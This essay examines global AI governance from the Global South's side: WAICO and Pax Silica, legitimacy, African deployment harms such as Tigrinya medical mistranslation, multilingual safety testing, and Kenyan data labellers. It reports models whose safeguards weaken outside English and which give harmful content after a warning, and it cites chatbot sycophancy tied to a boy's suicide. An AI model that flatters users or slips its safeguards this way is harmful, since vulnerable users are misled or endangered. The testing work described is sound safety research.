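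In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another small forum, an industry-funded standards body that would vet frontier models before they reach the American market. It would be modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute objects that the new body would answer to the US government. Foreign users might well benefit from the vetting, but they would have no representatives on the body.

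Schoemaker is more worried about Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, computing power and critical minerals that began in December 2025. Membership depends on political alignment with the United States. He compares Europe, which has ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make advanced chips, with a poor state that has nothing comparable. Europe can choose between depending on others and trying to build its own, he writes, while the poor state can only "accept this patron or that one".

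### China's organisation

China's government has built its appeal to the Global South on this complaint. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI development to be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country. A Chinese position paper to a UN meeting the same month said that all countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but attendance is the easiest form of inclusion for a host to provide.

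The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives its members more of a say. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including 10 in Africa and 12 in Asia, as well as Russia, Brazil and Venezuela (The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and by mid-August there were 38 signatories. No G7 or EU country has joined. Kenya, which 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists as an original signatory, is the only one of the 29 that also belongs to the testers' network.

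*Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), by Anna Sytnik, gives the most useful account of the agreement's terms. Sytnik belongs to a Russian expert council on BRICS, the grouping of large emerging economies, and has no obvious reason to criticize the project. Each member has one vote in the agreement's council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. This is more equal than the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on a country's economic weight and the United States can veto major decisions alone. At least 12 of the agreement's 38 signatories are African, and if all 38 ratified and voted, any 13 could defeat a proposal.

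Sytnik's doubts are about what happens before a vote. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the official treaty records. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and the secretariat's staff, but they don't have to rotate these posts. The organisation aims to help align technical standards but has no independent scientific body. It can accept money from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on one donor's share and no compulsory public register of gifts. Under such rules, a rich host can have a lot of influence without winning a vote, because its officials may draft the proposals and its money may pay for the projects.

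China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and centres for applying AI, set up with regional organisations. For a government that has never had a seat in the testers' network, these practical benefits may be worth more than a share in drafting principles. But WAICO, as Sytnik describes it, deals with training, joint projects and standards for civilian AI. Zambia has no obvious influence over Moonshot AI's release decisions through its vote in WAICO, or over OpenAI's through its seat in Geneva.

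Some large developing countries have not joined WAICO. By Sytnik's count, seven of the 11 BRICS members signed, while India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia did not. India wants to represent the Global South itself, partly through its own summit, and Sytnik thinks it would join only if WAICO proved genuinely multilateral. Bangladesh chose to be an observer. Many signatories still have to ratify the agreement. China's legislature did so in November, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relies on the Foreign Ministry.

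A member can use WAICO to improve its position with the Americans only if it is free to deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then became a founder of WAICO, which the WAICO agreement allows. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the US government has since drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they can't belong to both camps. The letter was only a draft, but if officials enforce it, Kazakhstan will keep what Nkrumah called the ability to change masters and lose the more valuable ability to play one off against the other. On this point, American policy is more exclusive than China's. China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, though the invitation required no concession from him.

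### Does exclusion make the rules illegitimate?

The joint statement at Geneva concluded that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". A legitimate authority has a right to make rules, not just the power to enforce them. Showing that rules are illegitimate because some people had no say in them requires a principle about who is owed a say. Political philosophers usually consider two such principles.

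The broader principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in it. This easily supports the campaigners' conclusion, but it also supports far too many other claims to a say. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, taken seriously, the principle would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Kenyans and Americans, for example, would have a claim to vote in each other's elections. Goodin was willing to apply the principle very widely, but few governments would be.

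Under the narrower principle, only people who must obey a rule are owed a say in it. The June order against Anthropic's models then looks less like a failure of representation. The US government gave the order to an American company, and a Kenyan developer who lost access was like any customer whose supplier withdraws a product. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion went further, because its licence rule for models trained abroad bound people with no vote in the United States. The charge of illegitimacy holds against that rule even under the narrower principle.

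Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more forgiving standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Under it, an international institution can be legitimate without giving every affected person a vote. It must have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives, follow its own stated procedures, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it. The testers' network probably meets this standard as long as it only issues guidance. It would be less likely to meet it if governments made its tests a condition of selling AI in countries that never joined. The June order was one government's act, so a standard for international institutions doesn't quite fit, but the order plainly left outsiders without the information they needed to contest it.

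Excluding people in other countries from AI safety decisions is most objectionable when the decisions are rules they must obey, and much less so when they are only advice. But a flaw in how officials made a rule doesn't settle whether to scrap it. If the US government dropped a rule on securing model weights because Brazilians had no part in writing it, AI companies would decide how to secure the weights, also without Brazilians' involvement.

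### Small clubs, large forums and unelected governments

A handful of American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and only their own governments can readily order them to do anything. Defenders of small forums often start from this fact. It explains why Washington and Beijing need to talk, but not the membership of most other bodies. Italy has no frontier developer, yet it took part in all seven initiatives in the UN's sample. Nigeria, with well over three times as many people, has no place in the testers' network. The location of a company's headquarters determines who can enforce a rule against it, but that doesn't mean nobody else should comment on the rule first.

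The complaint that universal forums are slow and weak has more evidence. The Geneva meeting produced no rule on frontier models, and the pandemic negotiators still haven't finished their annex after years of work. If a model started breaking into hospital systems, nobody would want to wait for a meeting in New York. But emergencies are a small part of governance. American officials, for example, spent months discussing the Diffusion Framework before they issued it. Small groups haven't reliably produced strong rules either. The testers' network issues guidance, the White House accord is voluntary, and the Framework's caps never took effect.

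Governments don't speak for all their people. Myanmar's ruling generals signed the WAICO agreement, as did Belarus. When Chinese diplomats defend a country's right to choose its digital path, they mean its government's right, which that government may use to watch or silence its citizens. Giving such a government a vote can leave a dissident or a data labeller worse off. This is a reason to include people outside government as well, as some campaigners and independent scientists already are, though nobody elected them. It is a poor reason to leave out Kenya, Brazil or South Africa, whose voters can remove their governments. The same objection applies when only a few people decide. American voters didn't choose the chief executives who signed the White House accord, and people in Nairobi chose neither those executives nor the American president.

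### Leverage without an invitation

A government may have some power over AI even if it has no seat in the bodies that make safety decisions. Besides treaty diplomacy, Abungu and colleagues point to a country's own laws. These can regulate the data centres and human-feedback firms that AI developers may need, and local developers who train a published model further, which could make it dangerous.

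The argument depends on the claim that a safety rule must hold everywhere to work at all. If that is true, any country where developers can escape the rule can ask for something in return for enforcing it. This bargaining power comes close to the fourth degree of inclusion, the ability to block.

This leverage is real, but few countries have much of it. Abungu and colleagues name India, Singapore and Brazil. When they wrote, India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, which is impressive for research but far short of the computing power used to train frontier models. Lesotho has nothing similar and would need a coalition to gain leverage. A country also needs relevant laws before it can use domestic law. Okolo and Raji found that only about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. The African Union's strategy isn't binding, and the AI bills in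 Nigeria and Kenya were still before their parliaments.

Southern governments also might not use their leverage to make AI safer. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these governments came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. At the Shanghai conference in July, Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He wanted countries to be able to seize the opportunities first. Mongolia was not among WAICO's original signatories, and a former president doesn't speak for its government. But a state that shares his view and has a data centre that a developer wants could use its bargaining power to get the safety rules relaxed.

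## Whose harms count as safety problems

In Geneva, António Guterres also argued that safety spreads with the technology once countries agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo objects that most international work on the subject measures what models can do and overlooks many of the harms that AI causes in Africa.

### The model and its surroundings

Testers can look for model risk in a laboratory by asking a model for help with a weapon or a break-in, and they would get much the same answer in London as in Nairobi. Deployment risk is harder to test for because it also depends on what happens when a system goes wrong. Orembo's examples are a credit-scoring system that quietly shuts out informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no way to appeal, and a medical translator that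 fails in a language nobody tested.

She considers deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons legitimate concerns. But she argues that a model can pass every test for them and still do harm, because common safety tools depend on institutions that their designers take for granted. A developer's transparency report helps a borrower in Lyon because a journalist may read it, a data protection authority may investigate, and a court may award damages. In a country without those institutions, the report gives a borrower no such protection. Similarly, a market trader who has never had a payslip may get a low credit score from a model that works exactly as intended, because its designers had in mind people whose employers and banks keep records on them.

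Sometimes the danger comes from the institution using the technology. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police say facial recognition helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and that activists object to it because of the government's human rights record. No foreign laboratory could have found that danger by testing the software, and the government would have to regulate cameras that it uses itself.

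Language blurs the distinction between the two kinds of risk. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but helps when the same person asks in another language, it has a defect that a laboratory can find if someone there speaks that language.

### A translation error that leaves no trace

Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), machine translation into Tigrinya has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes". It also rendered "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" as a statement that the patient had received intravenous insecticides.

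The panel took these examples from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), who ran medical sentences in Amharic and Tigrinya through a publicly available translation system. They examined translations, not patients, so their study doesn't show that anyone was harmed. A reader can still work out how harm could follow and why nobody might hear of it.

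Suppose a doctor who speaks no Tigrinya types the sentence about antibiotics and shows the patient the translation. It may be fluent, so neither of them has any warning that it is wrong. The patient reads that the staff have put insecticide into her vein and leaves before finishing treatment. The doctor records that she discharged herself. If she gets worse at home, her file won't mention the translation, because the clinic had no reason to keep it. A lawyer would have no evidence to show a court, and the developer would never receive an error report. A later count of AI incidents in the region would miss this one.

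The developer might have tested the system beforehand for help with weapons, hacking and deception, and it could have legitimately passed. A large hospital in Toronto would be more likely to notice the same error, because it can call an interpreter and has a complaints office.

Banning the tool might not help the patient, since human translators are scarce and she might otherwise get no explanation at all. Someone would need to measure how often the system makes errors, and in which sentences. Nigatu and colleagues found errors most often where the English contained synonyms, figurative language, a word order that differs from the target language's, or medical terms and descriptions of procedures, which fill discharge notes.

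Even testers who know the language can miss errors in medical translation if they test other subjects. *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* (2023) compared Google's and Microsoft's translators with Lesan, another system that supports Tigrinya, on snippets from 806 articles. The articles covered culture, business, politics, and science and technology, but medicine was not a separate category.

A careful clinic can't easily fix the fault either. Nigatu and colleagues tested two remedies available to users: rewording the English sentence before translation, and translating it through a related language first. Neither reduced the clinical risk when the underlying model was poor, and improving that model is the developer's job.

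### What the UN panel found

The panel reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. Its members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings, but not necessarily with every point. They conclude that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to AI's dangers because it relies on foreign software, has limited capacity to withstand or repair damage, and lacks the local data that would make systems perform well there.

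The support for this conclusion is uneven. The panel says that the Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse, but the paper it cites has a title describing a dataset of stereotypes, which seems an odd source for that claim. The panel also uses a much more concrete estimate, that people have manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries to make sexualised deepfakes, which takes only an ordinary app.

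The panel also found that AI models serve only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. More than 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations needed for inclusion. Recent studies suggest that the performance gap between dominant and neglected languages is not narrowing.

Some of the panel's evidence is encouraging. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved thousands of patients' sight. The screening worked because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified. An AI assistant in one country's national health app reached 93% accuracy in diagnosing patients at first contact, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to a clinical tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. These cases fit Orembo's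 account. A working health service can turn a correct result into treatment, just as it can catch a wrong one, and local adaptation can improve results.

The panel largely agrees with her about what to test. It holds that evaluators must assess the deployed system, including its tools, its users and the environment they work in, and not just the model. But it found that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, so its conclusions about the South rest on the least research.

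### What the multilingual tests found

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by nine members of the safety institutes' network, including Kenya. Singapore's institute led the testing, which covered two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

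The full test had 699 prompts. About a third were attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and the rest concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. A response counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Another AI model graded the responses, then people who knew the language graded them again, and their grades took precedence.

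Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against trickery was the weakest category, and in a few languages at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest category in most languages. English did worse than several other languages on privacy.

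The choice of model also made a large difference. One model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, and the gap reached 31 percentage points in one category in one language. A government that wants safer AI in its own language might therefore benefit considerably from comparing products before it buys.

The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often a response began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the automated grader passed it because of the warning. Covering a thousand neglected languages will therefore require people who speak them as well as computing power.

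Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They tested each language only once for the final results, had few human graders, and mostly used prompts first written in English. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' report on the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, first appeared in February 2025, so its results are weak evidence about models on sale in late 2026.

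The institutes picked languages in which they had fluent staff, so the selection partly reflects who took part. Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese and Hausa were missing. Telugu was included although India isn't in the network, so a country's absence doesn't always exclude its languages. The testers' location can also affect the result. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers, about 90% of them in southern and southeastern China, but Canada's institute handled the testing and judged the responses by the law and culture familiar to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright became useless because it involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

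The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes another of the network's exercises, a trial in late 2024 that measured one model's abilities in 14 languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third, in which Kenya again took part. That exercise tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats.

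The institutes already test for more than weapons and loss of control, so Orembo somewhat understates the range of their work. But her main objection still holds, because these exercises measure how a model responds. A health ministry could not learn from their results what happens to a patient who acts on a bad translation.

### Two lists of dangers

The African Union and frontier AI companies list very different risks. The Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy sorts risks into four groups: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias and error, structural risks such as job losses and wider inequality, and risks to African values. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of model capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

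The lists overlap little, partly because they serve different purposes. A developer can test before release whether a model writes working attack code, but questioning the model won't reveal how many call-centre workers in Accra will lose their jobs. Leaving employment off a list of pre-release tests therefore doesn't prove indifference to Ghanaians.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is easier to criticise. Its first framework, in 2023, tracked how well a model could change people's minds, but the 2025 version dropped this category and left the problem to other policies. Segun and colleagues name electoral interference with deepfakes first in their summary of Africa's particular risks. They also record that OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that had produced comments and articles to influence Ghana's presidential election. The company did act on the harm, but it no longer counted persuasion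 among the severe risks that could delay a model's release.

The 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold disadvantages small economies. A disaster could destroy everything Malawi produces in a year and still fall far short of it. The casualty threshold counts Malawians and Americans equally, so a disaster with mass casualties would probably qualify wherever it happened. But a collapse of Malawi's payment system probably wouldn't qualify, since it might kill nobody directly.

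### Epistemic injustice, or a division of labour?

Critics sometimes describe this neglect as epistemic injustice, a term the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) for wrongs done to someone specifically as a knower. She distinguished two forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker too little credibility, as when the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* refuses to believe a black defendant. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because society has no concept for it, and it lacks the concept because people like them had little part in shaping its ideas. Fricker's example is women's experience of sexual harassment before the term existed.

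AI safety governance could overlook harms in two ways. A testing body might ignore a Kenyan nurse's report of dangerous translations but act on an equally well-documented report from a hospital in Boston. Or its incident form might have categories for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for a patient whom a system misled in her own language. A report of that harm would be filed under "other", where nobody would notice a pattern even if a hundred similar reports followed.

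Neglect alone doesn't prove injustice of this kind. In Fricker's account, misjudging someone's credibility is testimonial injustice only if prejudice causes the mistake. An institute may leave out Tigrinya because its staff is small and none of them read the language. To tell this apart from injustice, an investigator could check whether the institute admits what it leaves out, gives reasons when it rejects evidence, and treats similar harms alike wherever they happen. The investigator could also check whether anyone else has the job of dealing with the harms it omits.

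There is some uncomfortable evidence on whether similar harms receive similar treatment. The UN panel recounts the suicide of a 14-year-old boy after long exchanges with a chatbot. His mother testified about the case to the US Congress, and families have sued companies over such deaths. No weapon or cyberattack was involved, but the panel now calls sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, a prominent "alignment and security failure". People can evidently widen the meaning of safety when they can take their evidence to courts and lawmakers. Tigrinya speakers have far less access to such institutions, especially ones with power over an American developer.

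This is clearer evidence of an unequal hearing than of prejudice. A documented death is much stronger evidence of harm than a mistranslation with no known victim, and any fair-minded expert would treat it as more urgent. But victims could stay unknown, as in the imagined clinic, so the lack of recorded injuries isn't very reassuring.

To prove testimonial injustice, critics would need an example of an institute rejecting an African report because of its source, and Orembo gives none. Her complaint is closer to hermeneutical injustice, since she says that the people who set the agenda have defined safety without the categories Africans need. Such evidence can still reach governments. Nigatu and colleagues published their study in November 2025, and eight months later the UN panel put it before every government in Geneva. It is much less clear that anyone deciding whether to release a model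 must consider it.

### Is fear of catastrophe a Northern concern?

A common claim is that people in rich countries worry about AI destroying humanity while people in poor countries worry about jobs and foreign control. Frimpong (2024) reviews 150 studies in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* and reaches roughly this conclusion. He lists "existential risks" among Western concerns, along with jobs and privacy, and finds that Africans fear unemployment, deeper inequality and dependence on Western technology.

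His method can't establish what the public thinks. He reviewed only English-language publications from 2018 to 2023, and he notes that this literature mostly reflects Western views. His source for Western fears of superintelligent AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose opinions don't represent Western opinion in general.

Polls show a less clear pattern. For its 2019 World Risk Poll, the Lloyd's Register Foundation asked more than 150,000 people in 142 countries whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. About 49% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America and 11% in East Asia.

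In 2025, the Pew Research Center instead asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It surveyed some 28,000 adults in 24 countries and ran a separate survey in the United States. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, as were 48% of Brazilians. In South Korea, which is rich and uses a great deal of AI, the figure was 16%.

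Neither poll included a question about catastrophe. A Brazilian who said she was more concerned than excited may have been thinking of fraud, her job or the end of the world. The answers also don't show which danger people would want their government to deal with first. Many respondents had little information on which to base their answers. Only 12% of Kenyans told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. The surveys are evidence against a simple divide between an anxious North and an untroubled South, but they don't show who fears catastrophe.

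Experts from the South take severe risks seriously. Eight of the UN panel's 40 members come from African countries, and the panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One of the eight, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, also co-wrote Segun and colleagues' paper on African AI safety, as did Stephanie Kasaon, who contributed to the institutes' multilingual tests. These researchers work on election interference and language gaps as well as frontier models, and evidently see no need to choose between them. But they are specialists and can't speak for farmers or shopkeepers in their home countries, just as Bostrom can't speak for Europeans.

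Even a perfect opinion survey would not establish whether the danger is real. People can overestimate or underestimate a risk, and a catastrophe would also harm those who had never worried about it. But polls can legitimately influence how governments divide money and attention among real dangers.

### When a narrow remit becomes a fault

The safety institutes' best defence is that they have to specialise, because their staff is limited and researchers everywhere know too little about severe model risks. The UN panel could not say how far AI helps private groups to make biological or chemical weapons, and it found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow developments in AI.

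The institutes are also among the few organisations that can examine a frontier model before its release, whereas anyone with an internet connection can test a public translation service. If Britain's institute moved its biological weapons testers to checking translated discharge notes, Ethiopians might end up less safe.

This defence justifies a narrow remit, but not leaving every other harm to local institutions, as Nigatu and colleagues' failed remedies show. A Tigrinya-speaking nurse can discover the fault, but only the developer can correct the model, so somebody has to report her finding to a company that may have little commercial reason to listen.

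The narrow remit becomes a fault when it alone defines "safe". Suppose a health ministry asks a supplier whether its model is safe, and the supplier replies that government experts in two countries spent weeks testing it. That may be true but irrelevant to the ministry's patients. A ministry with its own testers would ask what the experts had looked for and in which languages, but one without them may simply buy the product. If the product then harms patients, the safety regime will have contributed to the harm as well as overlooked it, because its reputation helped sell the product.

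The institutes' network doesn't certify models, and Vij and colleagues warn developers that safety in English may not carry over to other languages. But companies can mention government testing when they launch a model, and few buyers will read the list of limitations. It would take very little effort to publish, beside each result, which dangers were tested, in which languages and on what date. This would at least keep buyers from mistaking an accurate result about cyberattacks for a judgement about hospital care.

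The UN panel goes further and concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned. By that standard, one regulator could approve a system for a hospital in Leeds while another refused the same system for a clinic in Mekelle. African governments could write such a requirement into their purchasing rules without waiting for decisions in Geneva or London, perhaps with help from the regional testing institute that Orembo proposes. Few seem close to doing so. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the states in their data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

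## Who does the work that makes models safe, and who gains

A company that wants its chatbot to refuse abusive requests needs examples of abuse, and someone has to read and label each one. In late 2021, some of the people doing this work were in Nairobi and earned less than $2 an hour. This is extraction in its most literal form, because people in a poorer country did damaging work so that customers, most of them elsewhere, would get a safer product.

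### How a label becomes a filter

Language models learn from vast amounts of internet text, some of it vile, and can reproduce what they learned. One common defence is a classifier, a second model that estimates how likely a passage is to belong to a forbidden category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one.

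Labellers have little part in choosing the categories they apply. The company's staff first wrote the categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, most with grades of severity. The rules allow neutral mentions of violence but not threats or very graphic descriptions. One sexual category covers acts that could be illegal in real life, and the researchers mostly followed American law in defining it.

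Next, OpenAI collected text to label, much of it typed by its customers, with personal details masked. Forbidden content is rare in ordinary traffic. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, for example. OpenAI therefore used the latest version of the classifier to select passages that were probably forbidden or hard to classify, and added some random ones. This found up to 22 times as many forbidden examples as random selection. It saves a great deal of labelling time but fills the labellers' queue with the worst material.

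Labellers then sorted each passage according to written instructions. Auditors checked samples from every category and retrained labellers where they found problems. To catch remaining mistakes, engineers split the labelled data in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. If more than 30% of the disagreements they checked between the models and the labels turned out to be labelling errors, labellers relabelled all the disputed passages.

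The classifier learns from the labels until it can score new text by itself. A developer can use it to block a chatbot's answers, remove abusive text from later models' training data, or help train a chatbot to refuse. Labellers earn an hourly wage, while the company can use the classifier in millions of conversations.

### The Sama contracts

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four workers. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled them, in three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

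Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70. All four workers said the work had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful because managers wanted more output, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

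OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers took home at least $1.32 of this, or about 11%, and the senior staff who checked their work took home up to $2, or 16%. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, which would be 12% to 30%, but wouldn't say which jobs paid the most.

The rest was not all profit. According to Sama, the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, and the take-home figures are after tax. If every hour of labelling also needed 15 minutes of a checker's time at $2 an hour, the two workers would together take home $1.82, still less than 15% of the rate. Without Sama's accounts, an outsider can't tell how much of the remainder was profit.

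OpenAI valued the labelling contracts at about $150,000, enough to buy 12,000 hours at the agreed rate. The labellers' take-home pay for those hours would total between $16,000 and $24,000. By January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. It could have doubled the labellers' pay for much less than one San Francisco engineer's salary, so it hardly needed low wages to build the filter.

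Sama cancelled its labelling work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Sama had begun collecting images for a separate OpenAI project, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and did not open them. Managers also told workers that an earlier TIME report on Sama's Facebook moderators had prompted the decision. Most of the labellers moved to other work and lost their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

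### Courts, layoffs and a new law

The lawsuits that followed in Kenya mostly concern Facebook moderation. Moderators decide whether to remove posts, whereas OpenAI's labellers produced training data. But both groups worked for the same contractor and dealt with much of the same subject matter.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. A second group sued in March 2023 and grew to about 185 people. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company that had not employed them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 but refused to make the companies pay the moderators' salaries in the meantime, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

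The case has since moved slowly. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court postponed rulings due in February 2026. The court has also ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica presents this order as a victory for the moderators, though it settles none of their claims. The case came before the court again on 19 October. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) sets out the allegations, which include forced labour and union-busting and remain unproven.

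Kenya's government has tried to reassure the outsourcing industry. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that the National Assembly passed the relevant bill on 19 August 2026, after the High Court declined to stop it, and that Ruto had not yet signed it in late September.

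The bill doesn't give Sama what Ruto promised. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) explains that under the bill, contractors must answer workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work, which in effect frees clients such as Meta from liability. allAfrica reports that the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, defends the bill as a way to recognise remote and outsourced workers as employees. That would be a gain for those workers, but many would lose their claim against the richest company involved.

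In April 2026, Meta ended a large contract with Sama, which then announced 1,108 layoffs, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Under the new bill, workers in that position could sue only the contractor, which had just lost a major client. Yet Meta had considerable control over the work. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a laid-off employee given the pseudonym Grace said that everything ran on Meta's software, which recorded even her bathroom breaks.

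Grace earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax after more than ten years at Sama. Figures like this come from individual workers on different projects, so they can't show whether pay has improved across the industry.

Workers have tried to organise. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT made joint demands in Nairobi in 2023. Kenya now has a Data Labelers' Association, and campaigners urged the workers laid off in April to join the Africa Tech Workers Movement. Workers have little bargaining power because clients have many other suppliers. SOMO, a Dutch research group whose work Arends cites, counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries.

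### Machines and experts

Developers are also finding ways to use fewer human labels. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write passages about self-harm when real examples were scarce. Their classifier treated the phrase "black women" by itself as hateful. Adding 69,000 sentences built from templates raised its score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But adding a large amount of machine-written text without checking the labels made the classifier worse.

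In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used a model instead of human labellers to judge which answers were less harmful, based on written principles. Companies also need people with different expertise. A biologist is more useful than a general labeller for judging whether a model's answer would help someone grow a pathogen. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists.

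These changes should spare some people from reading abuse all day. They will also remove jobs in places like Nairobi, and the better-paid work that replaces them will go mainly to people with advanced degrees.

### Was the job better than the alternatives?

The exploitation argument is that companies took advantage of Kenyans' lack of options to buy dangerous work cheaply, and kept most of its value. The best objection is that the workers accepted the jobs because every alternative was worse.

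Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta* describes a laid-off Sama worker, Kamau (also a pseudonym), whose experience supports the objection. He earned about 32,000 shillings a month at Sama, compared with about 7,000 as a security guard. He had spent years unemployed, and the job let him move into his own home. He is one person, and he worked on Meta's products, but the OpenAI labellers' complaint when their project ended also supports the objection. If wealthy customers had boycotted Sama out of sympathy, Kamau and the labellers might have been worse off.

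Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage. Kenya has no universal minimum, but Perrigo compares the OpenAI labellers with receptionists in Nairobi, whose minimum was $1.52 an hour. Four times that is $6.08, well above the highest figure Sama gave for the OpenAI project. The most junior labellers earned $1.32 an hour, less than the receptionists' minimum, though the $1.32 was after tax and the minimum was probably before tax.

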